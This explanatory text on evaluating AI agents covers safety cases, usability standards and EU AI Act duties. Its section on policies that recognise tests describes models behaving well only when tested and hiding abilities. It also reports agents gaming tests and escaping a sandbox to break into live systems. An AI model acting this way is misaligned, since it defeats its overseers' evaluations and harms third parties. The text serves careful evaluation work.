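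The two evaluations also count attempts differently. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about a one in ten million chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so it would be useless for work that has to be right every time. But it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can recognise a success.

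Practical checks such as refusal rates and red-team results provide evidence about safeguards, because they show how hard it is to get dangerous help from the released product. They can't show that the model lacks the ability to give that help, because a model that refuses in ordinary use may comply once someone gets round its training. Severe-risk testers therefore try to reduce refusals and give the model good tools and many attempts. A low score is reassuring only if they tried hard enough to draw out the ability, and it doesn't rule out ordinary product failures, such as paying refunds to strangers.

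### When a policy recognises a test

Test results can be misleading if a policy behaves differently when it detects a test. Test cases often have recognisable features, such as invented company names, unusually tidy records or an obvious opportunity to misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could use features unique to the test environment to subvert the evaluation. A policy might behave better than usual to pass a safety test, or hide an ability so that it stays below a capability threshold. Training that rewards good behaviour on recognisable tests could produce the same pattern without any intent to deceive.

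Krentsel and colleagues give two examples of agents that exploited their tests. One agent had to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. It made the program six times as fast by no longer storing the data. The program still passed every correctness test because the test values were predictable and it could regenerate them on request. In July 2026, agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into live systems. Krentsel and colleagues quote a description of this as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Both cases show that an agent can respond to the test instead of doing the task as the testers intended, but they don't prove that the agents would have behaved well if they had thought the work was real.

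Suppose a policy recognises 90% of test cases as tests and behaves perfectly on them, but fails in 2% of the cases it takes for real. In 500 tests, only 50 would look real, so the testers would expect one failure, but about 36% of the time they would see none. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.6%, when the true rate in ordinary use is 2%.

The agent may behave differently when it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. The shop can replay anonymised past claims instead of invented ones, and compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. It can also search any reasoning the model writes down for mentions of testing, though their absence doesn't show that the model failed to detect the test. A proof that the payment tool enforces the £50 limit avoids the problem, because the limit applies whether or not the model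 detects a test.

### What outside evaluators can see

Developers run most severe-risk tests on their own models, so the public has to trust both the tests and the reporting. Two companies gave outsiders more access in autumn 2026. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to employees', and compared them to examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

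OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators with inside access can more easily discover that a company tested too weakly or left out a bad result. They still aren't fully independent, because the company decides whom to admit and what to redact. Readers of a redacted report also can't check the missing evidence, as with METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. A business that buys access to a model should check what the evaluators tested as well as what they concluded, because an assessment of weapons risks doesn't show how the model handles refunds.

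### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claims and evidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists formal constraints, monitors, fallback plans, hazard analysis and test results as possible evidence.

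For the first stage of release, in which clerks approve every payment on 1,000 claims, part of the shop's case might look like this:

- *Main claim:* Wrong payments will cost no more than £200 in total, and the benefit justifies that loss.
  - *Argument:* Money is lost only if the agent proposes a wrong payment and a clerk approves it. The loss is then limited by the size of the payment.
    - *Claim 1:* The agent proposes a wrong payment on at most 1% of claims. *Evidence:* the safety test on ordinary claims.
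    - *Claim 2:* Clerks catch at least two thirds of wrong payments. *Evidence:* the usability test with planted errors.
    - *Claim 3:* No payment exceeds £50. *Evidence:* a proof about the payment tool's code.
    - *Claim 4:* The agent settles more claims correctly and on time than the present process does. *Evidence:* the usefulness trial.

With these figures, the agent proposes about 10 wrong payments, clerks miss about 3, and the shop loses up to £167. The tree shows which results this conclusion depends on. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, a condition Dalrymple and colleagues also set for such calculations. They may not be independent, because the agent's mistakes may be the ones that look right to a clerk. If clerks missed all 10, the loss could reach £500. A shop willing to accept that loss wouldn't need Claim 2, but if its limit is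 £200, it should test clerks on mistakes the agent has actually made.

The tree includes usefulness because a loss of £167 may be reasonable if the agent provides a benefit in return, such as faster refunds, but not otherwise. But if the agent proposed wrong payments on 5% of claims, the tree's main claim would fail no matter how many customers the agent pleased.

The tree also omits harms that don't cost the shop money in refunds, such as a leaked address. A complete case needs a separate branch for them. Similarly, none of OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update measured flattery. Someone who didn't write the case should therefore look for missing harms, and the shop should revise the case when real use contradicts it.

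### When poor usability is itself a hazard

In medicine, usability evidence is a required part of the safety argument. IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices, treats poor interface design as a source of harm. Its central concept is the use error, an action or omission by the user that leads to a result the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. A nurse who means to enter 5.0 on a drug pump but enters 50 has made a use error. The standard requires the manufacturer to consider whether the keypad or display made the error likely, rather than dismiss it as carelessness.

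The manufacturer describes the intended users, the setting and the tasks, then identifies the use errors that could hurt someone. It tests and improves the design repeatedly. Finally, representative users carry out the hazardous tasks with the finished interface, and the manufacturer investigates their errors and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An overall success rate isn't enough to decide this, because an interface that 95% of nurses use correctly may still be unacceptable if the other 5% give an overdose.

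Even if a proof shows that a pump's controller keeps the drug level within safe limits, the pump still needs to be tested with nurses. The proof may assume that the nurse enters the patient's correct weight, and only a test with nurses can show how often that assumption fails. The standard doesn't apply to refund software, but the shop could use the same method. It could list the clerk's errors that would send money to the wrong person, then test the tasks where those errors can occur separately from tasks where an error would only be inconvenient.

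### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes testing and human oversight legal duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Usability tests of whether people can notice errors, correct the agent and stop it provide evidence on these points. They don't establish compliance by themselves, because the Act also imposes duties on documentation, data quality, record-keeping and other matters.

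The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A refund agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but its customers are entitled to know they are dealing with an AI.

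### What a pass on each check implies

| Practical check passed | What it implies for formal evaluation | What it does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent settles more claims correctly than clerks do. | A safety case can weigh this benefit against the remaining risk. | The agent is safe, or too weak to be dangerous. |
| At least 90% of first-time customers correct a wrong order number. | Customers like these can usually put that error right. | They would notice other errors, or the remaining failures are harmless. |
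| Clerks catch most planted errors. | Human review can count as a safeguard in a safety case. | They would catch as many of the agent's own errors on an ordinary day. |
| A clerk stops the agent within 30 seconds. | The case can limit the harm done after a clerk starts to react. | Someone will always be watching when a fault begins. |
| The agent pays nothing in 300 fraud attempts. | With 95% confidence, it fails on less than 1% of similar, independent attempts. | Payment is impossible, or new kinds of attack will fail. |
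| The arm's margin is positive in every recorded run. | The arm obeyed the 5 cm rule in those runs. | It will obey the rule from every starting position. |
| The model refuses nearly all harmful requests. | Its safeguards held against the requests in the test. | It lacks the dangerous ability, or would refuse a more determined attacker. |
| The system meets every pass bar. | The results can support a safety case for the tested version and context. | The list of harms is complete, or the system complies with the law. |
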